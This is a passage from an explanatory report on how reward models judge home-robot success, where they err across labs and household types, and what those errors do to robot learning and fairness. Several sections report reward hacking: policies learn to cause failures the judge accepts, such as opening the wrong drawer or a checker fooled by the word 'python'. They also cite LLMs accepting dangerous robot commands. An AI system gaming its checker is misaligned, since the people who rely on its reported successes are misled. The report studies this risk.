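Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a robot arm with each reward model and found that RoboReward signalled success too early. It often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and rewarded the mistake. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. On a two-stage task, it stayed at 20% with RoboReward and reached 70% with Robometer. They used the smaller RoboReward model, which had done slightly better in their ordering test, whereas Lee and colleagues used the larger one on their robot.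 Homes contain many similar objects, so rewarding the robot for picking up the wrong one could matter more there than on a laboratory table, although the experiment didn't test that.

Chen reused many of the same recordings to test RoboJev. The "unseen" set has 459 attempts from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera. The comparison set has 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm that appears in RoboJev's training data. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

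| Judge | Images per attempt | Familiar robot | Unseen laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10, plus final side views | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| The model RoboJev started from | Same | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9 | 73.9 |
| Robometer | Whole video | 67.7 | 59.8 |

Extra training raised RoboJev's score by 7 points on the familiar robot but didn't improve it elsewhere. In the unseen laboratories, it did slightly worse than its starting model, though the difference could be due to chance. This is the clearest published example of a reward model whose improvement didn't carry over to new places.

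Still, the 17-point drop shouldn't be attributed entirely to unfamiliarity, because the general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Chen didn't train on the SO-101, also fell by 14 to 18 points. The attempts in the unseen laboratories are probably harder for anyone to judge. Chen mentions that tasks filmed from the robot's wrist and long tasks such as stirring and folding remain difficult.

Robometer's low figure needs some explanation, because these are much the same scenes in which it did so well at ordering attempts. Chen also reports the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's was 0.818 in the unseen laboratories, which is respectable. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the best balanced accuracy that any threshold could give is

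$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Robometer this comes to about 74%, so the fixed threshold of 0.5 cost it roughly 14 points. For RoboJev, with an AUROC of 0.890, the best possible figure is about 81%, only 2 or 3 points above what it achieved. Poor results in a new place can thus come from a badly placed threshold or from an inability to tell success from failure, and balanced accuracy alone doesn't show which.

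RoboJev's probabilities were also less accurate in the unseen laboratories. The average gap between its predicted probability and the actual success rate grew from 3.2 points on the familiar robot to 14.8 in those laboratories, where the predictions were often too low. Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the model, so results in a new laboratory may be somewhat worse.

### Fourteen sources and one yes-or-no question

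*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) combines 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which were recorded on real robots. It keeps each source's own label for whether the robot succeeded, and three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. The paper tests 13 models on judging whether each attempt succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 averaged across sources, or about one wrong answer in four.

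Its accuracy again depended heavily on the source. The table shows seven of the real ones.

| Robot and job | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 (31B) | RoboReward (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, moving items between bins | 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| UR5 arm, picking, placing and pushing | 139 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| WidowX arm, household scenes | 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Franka arms, scenes at several institutions | 100 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
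| SO-100 arm, kitchen-style tasks | 144 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Seven robot set-ups, many skills | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Franka arm, assembling parts on a board | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The same judge scored between 0.60 and 0.89 across the three Franka rows, so the type of arm can't explain much of the variation. Navasardyan and colleagues think the main factor is what someone would have to see to judge success. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on whether two things were properly in contact. No model exceeded 0.60 on the assembly board. This explanation rests partly on an informal look at a small share of the mistakes, but it fits the results by source fairly well.

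If this is right, part of the problem is the same in every home. A reward model would be as likely to mistake a nearly shut fridge door for a closed one in a rich kitchen as in a poor one. An unfamiliar home would add errors mainly where its layout or objects make the result harder to see or recognise.

FailBench can't show how much that adds, because all its robots are tabletop arms with simple two-fingered grippers, and none of them drives around a home. A few sources do have household scenes or kitchen tasks, and models did neither especially well nor especially badly on them. A further complication is that the failures in the table's household scenes are edited versions of successful attempts.

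### When specialist training makes a judge worse

Five of the 13 models were specialist failure detectors, and each scored below the general model it had started from. For two of them the difference was 0.003 or less, effectively a tie. RoboReward fell further behind, scoring 0.619 against its starting model's 0.675. In the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, the same kind of training had cut the model's grading error from 0.892 to 0.665. Together with Chen's results, this is good evidence that a specialist judge's score on its developer's own data is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere.

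The published score may be a poor measure of performance even on the developer's own data. RoboFAC, another specialist, reported 80.6% accuracy on a test in which about 80% of the attempts were failures. A model that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly the same. In FailBench, RoboFAC's model answered "failure" to 58 of 60 attempts from that same source, although half of the 60 were successes.

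Specialist training may still work. FailBench doesn't include Robometer, which held up better than RoboReward in scenes that neither had trained on. When Sudhakar and colleagues trained a judge on both successes and failures in their simulated kitchens, it was right on 93.6% of frame pairs overall and on 91.4% of pairs showing objects it had never trained on. That is encouraging for homes with unfamiliar crockery, but the new objects appeared in the same eight tasks and simulator.

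### The effect of cropping

Navasardyan and colleagues found that cropping the video was a simple way to improve accuracy. The object a verdict depends on often fills only a few dozen pixels of a wide picture, so they first showed a model four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a box around the relevant region. They then cropped the video to that box and asked for a verdict as usual. When Gemini 3 Flash both drew the boxes and gave the verdicts, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

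Accuracy rose most in wide shots with small objects, for example by 10.7 points in one simulated source and by 7 points for the Franka arms at several institutions. It fell by 4 points in the household scenes, but that drop represents only a few attempts.

Cropping may not suit a home robot, for two reasons. The researchers cropped only the pictures from fixed cameras and sent those from moving cameras whole, but a home robot that drives around carries its cameras with it. The method also depends on the model finding the right region. If the model doesn't recognise a basin on the floor as the place for washing up, it may crop out the dishes. The second problem is a guess, since nobody has tried cropping in homes of different kinds.

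A majority vote of the three best models helped even less than cropping. It scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone, and cost about three times as much.

### Judges lean in different directions

When the evidence was unclear, the models in FailBench tended to answer "success". Navasardyan and colleagues saw this mainly in the written reasoning of Gemma 4, which often mentioned the doubtful detail before the model labeled the attempt a success. For one failed stacking attempt, the reasoning included "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another attempt, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stayed empty in every later frame, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. Its reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, so too little reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause of the errors.

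The apple example comes from a set of 30 staged failures in household kitchens, the part of FailBench most like a home robot's work. Gemma caught 73% of these failures, Gemini 3 Flash 40% and RoboReward none. The set is small, and the results are not very stable. Gemini caught 57% in a second run with less randomness in its answers. The set also contains no successes, so a judge that labeled every attempt a failure would get a perfect score.

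Judges can be too harsh as well as too generous, and the same judge can err in opposite directions on different recordings. RoboReward marked all 30 failed attempts in the kitchens as successes and gave full marks for wrong objects in the Robometer experiment. Across FailBench as a whole, however, it shared more than half of its mistakes with RoboFAC, which answers "failure" to nearly everything, so most of RoboReward's mistakes there must have been false failures. RoboJev was also too pessimistic in new laboratories. A test in one home therefore gives little indication of which mistake to expect in the next.

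### When the camera misses the decisive moment

Most of these tests assume that the video always shows enough to judge what the robot did. Liang, Lin and colleagues built *RRM-Bench-1K* partly to test how reward models handle videos that don't. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, filmed by up to three cameras. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or undone, and whether each camera showed enough to judge it. More than a third of the single-camera videos didn't show enough, or showed only part of what was needed.

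In a test of 27 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly all did worse when the camera missed part of the evidence, and none could signal that the decisive view was missing. Most of the evaluators that compared two frames at a time reported progress even when the video showed none of the task.

This finding reflects how people currently use these models as much as the models themselves. The researchers queried the general models with fixed prompts. A prompt that allowed "I can't tell" might sometimes get that answer, but we don't know whether it would come at the right times. Adding cameras is a more reliable remedy. The five evaluators designed to take several views did better with an obstructed camera plus two others than with one good camera.

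In homes, cameras will probably often miss the result of a robot's task, because it is behind a closed cupboard door or the room is crowded. If this happens more often in one kind of home, the reward model will make more mistakes there, even if it recognises everything in view. The benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens in any kind of home, because its robots work at standard test stations.

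The evaluators were reasonably good at comparing whole attempts at a task. GPT-6.1 Sol and two others picked the most complete attempt at least three-quarters of the time, while random choice would have been right less than half the time. The evaluators were much worse at noticing setbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol detected between 24% and 36% of the moments when the robot lost progress, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

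The hardest setbacks to detect were objects put in the wrong place. Unlike a dropped plate, a plate set down neatly on the wrong shelf looks like progress, and the specialist evaluators missed at least half of such errors. The instructions in these tests state where an object should go, but in a home the right place often depends on the household's habits. Evaluators that have trouble checking a stated destination will probably have more trouble with an unstated one, though no published study has tested this.

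### Results by household do not exist

Searches have found no published test that reports a reward model's errors by household income or region, so a deployer cannot currently look up whether a reward model makes more mistakes in poor homes than in rich ones. Liang, Lin and colleagues compare their benchmark with 12 others on how they handle failures, partial completion and camera views, but not on where the recordings come from. A robot company may have such error figures and keep them private, or the searches may have missed a result in an appendix.

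Sorting the existing results differently can't show how error rates vary between kinds of homes. Chen has released 20,628 individual predictions, so anyone can calculate error rates for each laboratory. But laboratories have no household income, and a laboratory table in Dallas or Tokyo doesn't represent homes in Texas or Japan. Measuring that variation would require the same robot, with the same cameras, to attempt the same tasks in homes of known and different kinds.

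Models name household objects much less accurately in photographs from poor homes, and robot judges lose accuracy in unfamiliar laboratories, but even together these findings don't give an error rate for robot judges in poor homes. The judges' accuracy gap could be smaller than the one in photographs, because a judge is told the task and sees the object move. It could also be larger, because real rooms are darker and more crowded than test stations and the judge has to know what the household means by "done".

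Some tests also leave out the cases in which homes may differ most. Lee and colleagues dropped attempts whose grade a person couldn't confirm, and Navasardyan and colleagues replaced attempts they found to have ambiguous labels. Chen reports that a person couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of 200 attempts from public robot recordings. RoboJev's accuracy of 93.3% was measured only on the other 135, of which it got 126 right.

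## What a wrong judgment does to the robot's learning

More accurate reward models tend to train better robots, as Lee and colleagues found on a real robot arm. But the overall error rate doesn't fully predict how well a robot will learn, because some mistakes only slow its learning while others train it to do the wrong thing.

### One threshold for two homes

Suppose a developer turns CLIP's similarity score into a success detector for "clean dishes put away in a kitchen". They record six episodes in the fitted kitchen and set the threshold at 0.25, about midway between the lowest-scoring success and the highest-scoring failure. The scores below are invented, and those in the single room are 0.025 lower than those in the fitted kitchen.

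| Episodes | Fitted kitchen | Single room |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes put away | 0.262, 0.266, 0.271 | 0.237, 0.241, 0.246 |
| Dishes not put away | 0.229, 0.234, 0.240 | 0.204, 0.209, 0.215 |

The threshold makes no errors in the kitchen but rejects every success in the single room. The scores in the single room still separate good attempts from bad ones, and a threshold of 0.225 would work there. But no threshold works in both homes, because the single room needs one below 0.237 and the kitchen needs one of at least 0.240.

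Nwatu and colleagues found a gap of 0.023 between photographs from the poorest and richest homes, so a shift of this size is plausible.

If the robot practises in the single room, every attempt earns 0, so the rewards give the learning algorithm no information about which attempts were better. Using the raw score as the reward would avoid this particular failure, because the best attempt still scores highest.

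The camera's position, which differs between a floor stove and a worktop, could cause such a shift. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to embed images of five simulated robot tasks from three viewpoints. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the images grouped by viewpoint, not by task. Such maps can exaggerate how separate the groups are, so this is evidence that viewpoint matters, but not of how much it lowers the reward.

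Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by training the encoder on 500 images from several viewpoints. They split each image's embedding into a scene part and a view part, then had the model rebuild pictures from the scene part of one image and the view part of another. After this training, the scene embeddings grouped by task, and robots learned two tasks about equally well from three camera positions. They also set the score threshold from the robot's early attempts in each environment. Both ideas could help in homes, but all the experiments were in simulation.

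Even a threshold chosen for one room may not separate successes from failures. *FuRL* (2024) compared the scores of an expert policy with those of a partly trained policy that never completed the task. The scores overlapped a good deal, and the failing policy sometimes scored higher than the expert did at the moment of success.

### How errors weaken the reward

Let p be the probability that the policy completes the task, t the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. An accepted episode earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Real successes then contribute pt to the average reward and failures contribute (1 − p)f, so

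$$\mathbb{E}[R]=pt+(1-p)f=f+(t-f)\,p$$

The first f is the same for every policy, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The signal comes from t − f, the amount by which the average reward rises as p goes from 0 to 1. This equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so a judge that guesses gives no signal.

Take two homes with invented error rates. In the first, t is 0.95 and f is 0.05, and in the second, t is 0.70 and f is 0.30. The signal falls from 0.90 to 0.40. If a new policy succeeds 55% of the time and the old one 45%, the average reward differs by 0.09 in the first home and 0.04 in the second. The random variation between episodes is about the same in both, and the number of episodes needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size:

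$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.40}\right)^2\approx 5.1$$

The comparison takes about 480 episodes of each policy in the first home and about 2,450 in the second, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. At two minutes per episode, running both policies takes 32 hours of robot time in the first home and 163 in the second.

RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 95.2% on a familiar robot and 78.2% in unseen laboratories. By the same calculation, comparing two policies would take about 2.6 times as many episodes in those laboratories as on the familiar robot.

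Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how t − f affects a common training method, in which the algorithm compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better-scoring ones. If t − f is positive, the policy should eventually get as good as it would with perfect rewards, but more slowly. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. When they trained a language model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards, learning reversed at about the predicted point.

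Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of language models, conclude that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Slower learning may be a problem for someone whose robot practises for an hour a day, even if the robot eventually learns.

### What a filter lets through

When the judge selects episodes for the next policy to imitate, the important measure is how many of the kept episodes are real successes. The table shows 100 attempts in each of the same two homes by a weak policy that succeeds 20% of the time.

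| | First home (t = 0.95, f = 0.05) | Second home (t = 0.70, f = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes kept | 19 | 14 |
| Failures kept | 4 | 24 |
| Share of kept episodes that are real successes | 83% | 37% |

The second home supplies more training episodes, but most of them show the robot failing. A developer who counts only accepted episodes would think the robot was doing better there.

Filtering multiplies the odds of success among the kept episodes by t/f, which is 19 in the first home and about 2.3 in the second. If each new policy succeeds as often as the episodes it imitated, which is a generous assumption, the robot in the first home reaches 83% success after one round of filtering and training. The robot in the second home reaches 37% after one round, 58% after two, 76% after three and 88% after four.

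So a filter depends on the ratio of t to f, while a training reward depends on their difference. In the earlier example, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.725 in both homes. It accepted 95% of successes and 50% of failures in the fitted kitchen, and 50% of successes and 5% of failures in the single room. The difference is 0.45 in both homes, but with a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, only 32% of the episodes kept from the kitchen would be real successes, compared with 71% from the single room.

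False successes are especially damaging early in training, when nearly every attempt fails. If a robot succeeds once in 100 attempts, even the good judge (t = 0.95, f = 0.05) accepts about five failures for every real success. This probably helps explain a result in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), where researchers flipped a robot's rewards at random. Performance fell sharply as false successes increased, but false failures did much less harm. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) similarly reports that an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* did worse with rewards that included false successes than with no reward for following instructions.

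### When the policy learns to cause the mistake

The formula makes the judge look better than it is, because it assumes that t and f stay the same whatever the robot does. If the judge reliably accepts one particular kind of failure, the policy can learn to produce that failure, and f rises during training.

Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which a language model was trained on arithmetic. Its accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, but only 0.6% when the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". A trigger that worked only half the time did not dominate training in this way.

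A reward model's wrong judgments can be hard to notice when the robot's success rate also rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer for the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the arm opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the policy from before Robometer training and 24.2% with the policy from after it.

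The average scores before training explain this. Robometer gave successes 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Under gentle training, a kind of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for everything it could replace. Most early attempts achieved nothing and scored low, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both earned above-average rewards. Robometer's overall accuracy didn't show this problem. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

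Whether this happens can depend on how the objects are arranged. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a similar cube alone. Luo and colleagues used the initial scores to predict which of three set-ups would go wrong, and in that set-up stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, the same reward model eliminated the mistake. A home's layout can therefore cause problems even if the reward model recognises every object in it.

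### Rewording the instruction

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (June 2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues report a more complete failure. They trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with an untuned VLM judging every step. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The VLM often signalled success too early, for instance while the arm was still lifting the nut.

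Demo2Reward tries to correct wrong judgments by rewriting the instruction given to the vision-language model (VLM) that judges the robot, leaving the model itself unchanged. It starts from a few demonstrations (three for each simulated task), labeled to show when the task is complete, and cuts them into clips of every length. A second VLM looks at the clips that the first got wrong and proposes a new wording, which the method keeps if it scores better on the clips. The method repeats this process 100 times. The score gives a correctly rejected failure 100 times the weight of a correctly accepted success.

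The table gives the percentage of clips that the judge accepted before and after rewording.

| Simulated task | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a can | 100 → 68.8 | 26.1 → 0 | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 33.3 → 6.7 | 1.4 → 0 | 0.32 → 0.07 |
| Fit a round nut on a peg | 0.6 → 14.9 | 5.3 → 0 | −0.05 → 0.15 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 → 41.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.41 |

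The last two rows show that the theoretical worst cases do occur. With the round nut, the judge was more likely to accept a failure than a success. With the stick, it rejected everything, as the threshold did in the single room.

In the first two rows, t − f fell but the policies learned better, which is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. The most likely reason is that the formula treats a false success as no worse than a false failure, while a policy can learn to exploit only false successes. However, the percentages come from clips of a few demonstrations, so t − f could have been quite different on the policies' own attempts.

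Demo2Reward trained a policy for a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot. The policy was about as good as one trained with success measured from the arm's position. After around 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

The new wordings depend closely on what the VLM detects in one scene. One calls a blue stick "red", which apparently was a better match for what the VLM detected in the image. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if visual conditions change after the demonstrations. An instruction tuned in a kitchen with cupboards might well end up requiring a closed cupboard door, and the robot could never meet that requirement on an open shelf.

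### One judge, opposite effects

The same reward model can help a robot with one task and harm it on another. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks on real robots. A VLM scored the progress visible in frames from each attempt. The researchers copied the best attempts several times, kept the promising part of others, discarded the low-scoring ones and trained the policy to imitate the resulting set. They did this once with an untuned Qwen3-VL and once with a version trained to score progress. The table gives success rates in percent over 60 trials.

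| Task | Before | Untuned judge | Tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3 | 31.7 | 55.0 |
| Open a drawer | 46.7 | 18.3 | 61.7 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 |

The untuned judge raised the average from 34% to 48%, but a developer looking only at the average would miss that it cut drawer-opening from 46.7% to 18.3%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Can-stacking also fell, though that could be chance. On tissue-pulling, the untuned judge did at least as well as the tuned one.

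Wu and colleagues don't report how often each judge was wrong on these recordings, so the cause of the split isn't clear. Perhaps a tissue coming out of a box is easier to see than a drawer only partly open. A good result on one chore is weak evidence of a good result on another, and the same may be true from one home to another.

A simulation study links the judge's errors to the robot's learning more directly. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had policies practise inside a video model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. An untuned Qwen3-VL judged which attempts succeeded. On one group of tasks, about 91% of the attempts it accepted were real successes, and it found about 92% of all successes. On a group with unfamiliar goals, 61.1% of the attempts it accepted were real successes, and it found 24.5% of all successes. With the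 best version of the video model, the policies' success rate rose by 11.2 percentage points on the unfamiliar goals, compared with 18.4 to 33.4 points on the other three groups.

The VLM's judgments may not fully explain the small gain on unfamiliar goals, because policies trained with true rewards also gained only 13.0 points there. Still, this was the only group of goals on which those policies finished ahead of the ones trained with the VLM's judgments.

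The researchers also trained a small success classifier on ten demonstrations per group, one for each task. The average success rate of policies that learned from it fell from 43.4% to 31.7%. The classifier had learned what expert demonstrations look like and misjudged everything less tidy. Adapting a reward model to a new home with a handful of perfect examples could cause the same problem.

### Stopping and trying again

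After training, a robot may still use the judge to decide when a job is finished. Suppose it keeps trying until the judge accepts an attempt, and each attempt starts afresh with a 20% chance of success. The filter calculation then implies that when the robot stops, the job is really done 83% of the time in the first home and 37% of the time in the second.

False failures make the robot repeat a job it has already finished, and each repeat is another chance to break a plate. With t at 0.70, if errors were independent from one attempt to the next, the robot would repeat a finished job about 0.43 times on average, which is a minor nuisance. But errors in one home are unlikely to be independent, since the shelf, the light and the camera angle stay the same. In the threshold example, the robot in the single room never stops unless it has a limit on attempts.

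Luo and colleagues report a case in which the stop signal was misleading. Robometer's recommended training recipe ends an episode when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In the drawer task, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

Which mistake is worse depends on the job. If the robot wrongly concludes that it has turned off a gas flame, the flame stays on. If it wrongly concludes that it hasn't, it checks again. With costs $C_{FS}$ for a false success and $C_{FF}$ for a false failure, the robot should stop only when the probability of success is above

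$$\frac{C_{FS}}{C_{FS}+C_{FF}}$$

If leaving the flame on is 20 times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is about 0.95. For putting dishes on a shelf, the two errors might be equally bad, which would make the threshold 0.5. The rule needs accurate probabilities, though, and RoboJev's were off by an average of 14.8 points in unseen laboratories, and were often too low. With probabilities like those, a threshold of 0.95 could make the robot keep checking a stove that is already off.

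A reward model that judges only finished episodes can't prevent accidents during the task, such as a robot tipping over a pan of hot oil. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, that a single wrong action can damage the hardware, so a check often has to come before the task ends. Zhou and colleagues say that using reward models in practice requires safety limits and human checks because of false successes, and that developers should audit the models for bias about cultures and types of object.

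### How unfamiliar homes drop out of the data

Filtering also changes which homes the next policy learns from. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind. A robot attempts tasks, and its recordings are used to improve a video model that generates imaginary attempts. A reward model discards the imaginary attempts it judges to be failures, and the policy trains on the rest together with the real successes. Success rates rose 39.2 percentage points above those of the original policy. But the researchers labelled the real attempts themselves and first trained the reward model on those labels, because the untuned VLM wasn't accurate enough.

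Suppose a company runs a similar loop on real recordings from many homes, without labels from each home. The numbers are invented. In each round, robots record 500 episodes in fitted kitchens and 500 in single rooms. The judge accepts 5% of failures in both settings, but 95% of successes in the kitchens and only 50% in the single rooms. After the first round, the robots improve in the kitchens and stay the same in the single rooms.

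| | Fitted kitchens | Single rooms | Single rooms' share of kept episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, real success rate | 40% | 40% | |
| Round 1, episodes kept | 205 | 115 | 36% |
| Round 2, real success rate | 60% | 40% | |
| Round 2, episodes kept | 295 | 115 | 28% |

Half the recordings come from the single rooms, but their share of the training data falls to 36% and then 28%. With the threshold from the start of this section, that share would be zero after the first round. The 115 kept episodes are probably not typical either, since the judge is more likely to accept episodes from the single rooms that look most like fitted kitchens.

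The company may not notice, because its success figures also come from the judge. In the first round, the robots do equally well in both kinds of home, but the judge accepts 41% of episodes from the kitchens and 23% from the single rooms. These figures make single rooms look harder for robots, so a manager might reasonably decide to collect less data there. If the company then trains its next judge on the kept episodes, that judge will have even fewer examples of finished jobs in single rooms.

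No published study has followed a robot-learning loop across different kinds of home, so it is unknown whether this happens in practice, or how fast. The nearest evidence comes from web images, where Hong and colleagues found that filtering with CLIP removed a larger share of the material from non-Western websites. A robot loop could be worse in one respect, because it applies the filter again in every round.

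## Which households bear the failures

When a robot misjudges its own work, the people in the home may find dirty plates on the shelf or a broken cup, or have a stranger look through the robot's camera to fix the problem. If reward models work less well in homes unlike their training data, the people in those homes will face these problems more often. Nobody has published figures on how much more often, so the error rates in the examples below are invented.

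### What a wrong verdict costs a resident

After a false success, the robot reports that the washing-up is done and returns to its charger. A resident who is at home sees the full basin and sends the robot back, so the mistake does little harm. Someone who is out, or who can't get up to check, relies on the report. If the task was to turn off a gas flame or dry a wet floor, the same mistake can injure someone, and the danger may be greater in a small home. In a single room, the stove is a few steps from the bed, and a bucket left on the floor may block the only path to the door.

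Apart from the risk of breakages, false failures mostly waste time. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, mention press accounts of home robots that sometimes spilled water when reaching for a mug and often needed more than ten minutes to fold one garment. At that speed, a robot that needlessly refolds ten shirts wastes over an hour and a half. A household that buys its water by the bucket also pays for the water used in every needless second wash.

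When a robot's judge rejects an attempt, the robot may also call for human help. According to The Robot Report, owners of Neo, a humanoid home robot from 1X, can schedule a remote operator to guide it through chores it hasn't learned. Suppose a robot attempts ten chores a day, completes eight, and calls an operator whenever its judge rejects an attempt. In both homes the judge rejects 95% of failures, but it also rejects 5% of successes in the fitted kitchen and 50% in the single room. The robot then makes an average of 2.3 calls a day in the kitchen and 5.9 in the single room, where four of the calls are about chores it has completed.

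Each time the robot calls a remote operator, a stranger can see into the home, which Notebookcheck reports makes many people uneasy. 1X promises "no-go" zones that the robot will never enter and the ability to blur people's faces. No-go zones do little for a family living in one room, because an operator who checks the dishes also sees the bed. Blurring faces doesn't hide private belongings such as medicine.

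The extra 3.6 calls a day also cost money. At five minutes each, they take about nine hours of operator time a month. If an operator costs $15 an hour, that is $135, more than a quarter of the $499 monthly subscription listed on 1X's *NEO Home Robot* page. A company that charges everyone the same has a reason to avoid customers in single rooms, while charging by use makes those customers pay for the judge's mistakes. Their robots may also improve more slowly if the company uses the same judge to select its training data.

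### Does a model's bias reach the robot?

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022). They tested a published robot system that uses an unmodified copy of CLIP to help find the object named in a command. In simulation, they put two blocks, each covered with a photograph of a different person's face, in front of a robot arm and gave it commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". They ran 1.3 million trials using 62 commands.

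In one experiment, a robot arm put blocks with women's faces in a box in about 40% of runs and blocks with men's faces in about 50%. The largest gap, between Black women and Asian men, was 11.7 percentage points. When the command used the word "criminal" instead of "person", the arm chose Black men's faces about 10% more often.

Hundt and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of groups, but the size of the gaps is more informative, because with so many trials even a difference of less than one point is significant. Their result on commands with no right answer is more useful for home robots. Most of the commands were of this kind, since a face doesn't show who is a doctor, yet the arm held back in only a third of the trials with them. The reward models in *RRM-Bench-1K* had a similar problem, as none could signal that the camera had missed the view needed for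 a judgment.

This experiment is good evidence that bias in a frozen pretrained model can affect what a robot does, but much weaker evidence about households, because it varied faces rather than homes and left social class for future work. CLIP also helped choose the robot's movements rather than judge whether it had finished.

Later studies test newer models, but still not in homes. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* that language models accepted dangerous instructions for robots, including taking away people's mobility aids. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), a robot guided by OpenAI models had to choose a staff member to handle a document and consistently chose the same one over 100 runs.

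Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed eight VLMs pictures of faces and asked questions about hiring, law and health. The models' main failure was drawing conclusions that no face can support, rather than treating groups differently. The weakest model drew such conclusions on 99% of the questions that the picture couldn't answer. Equal treatment is thus a limited goal, because a reward model that guesses in every home treats all households alike. For models that work with video, *VMDT* (2025) describes comprehensive fairness tests as "notably absent" and offers one with 6,094 prompts on social stereotypes and decision-making.

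### Measures of fairness

In *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, a survey of the technical, ethical and legal work, Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) found no standard fairness measure for robots that learn. They doubt that one measure could suit every culture and situation. However, several measures from other areas of machine learning can be applied to a reward model.

Let A be the household group, let Y be 1 if the task was really done, and let Ŷ be 1 if the judge accepts it. The false-success rate (FS) and false-failure rate (FF) for group a are

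$$FS_a=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=a),\qquad FF_a=P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,A=a)$$

A judge satisfies "equal opportunity" if FF is the same for every group, and "equalized odds" if the false-success rate is also the same. FF, which the survey calls the false-negative rate, is the number of false failures divided by the number of real successes. The survey prints the wrong denominator. Equal opportunity suits decisions such as loans, where a yes benefits the applicant. Nobody benefits when a judge wrongly accepts that a stove is off, so a developer who used this measure would equalise false failures, which are less dangerous than false successes.

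Worst-group accuracy is the judge's accuracy in the group where it does worst. Its advantage is that a developer can't raise it by making the judge worse for the other groups.

Demographic parity requires the judge to accept the same share of attempts in every group. A common rule tolerates a lower group's acceptance rate if it is at least 80% of the higher group's. In the earlier example of a company that filters its own recordings, the judge accepted 23% of episodes from single rooms and 41% from fitted kitchens, a ratio of 56%. A company can calculate this ratio from its logs without knowing which tasks were actually done, so it is a useful warning sign. It is a poor target because, if robots do fail more often in crowded rooms, the judge could accept equal shares only by making more false successes there or more false failures elsewhere.

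### Why one threshold can't satisfy everyone

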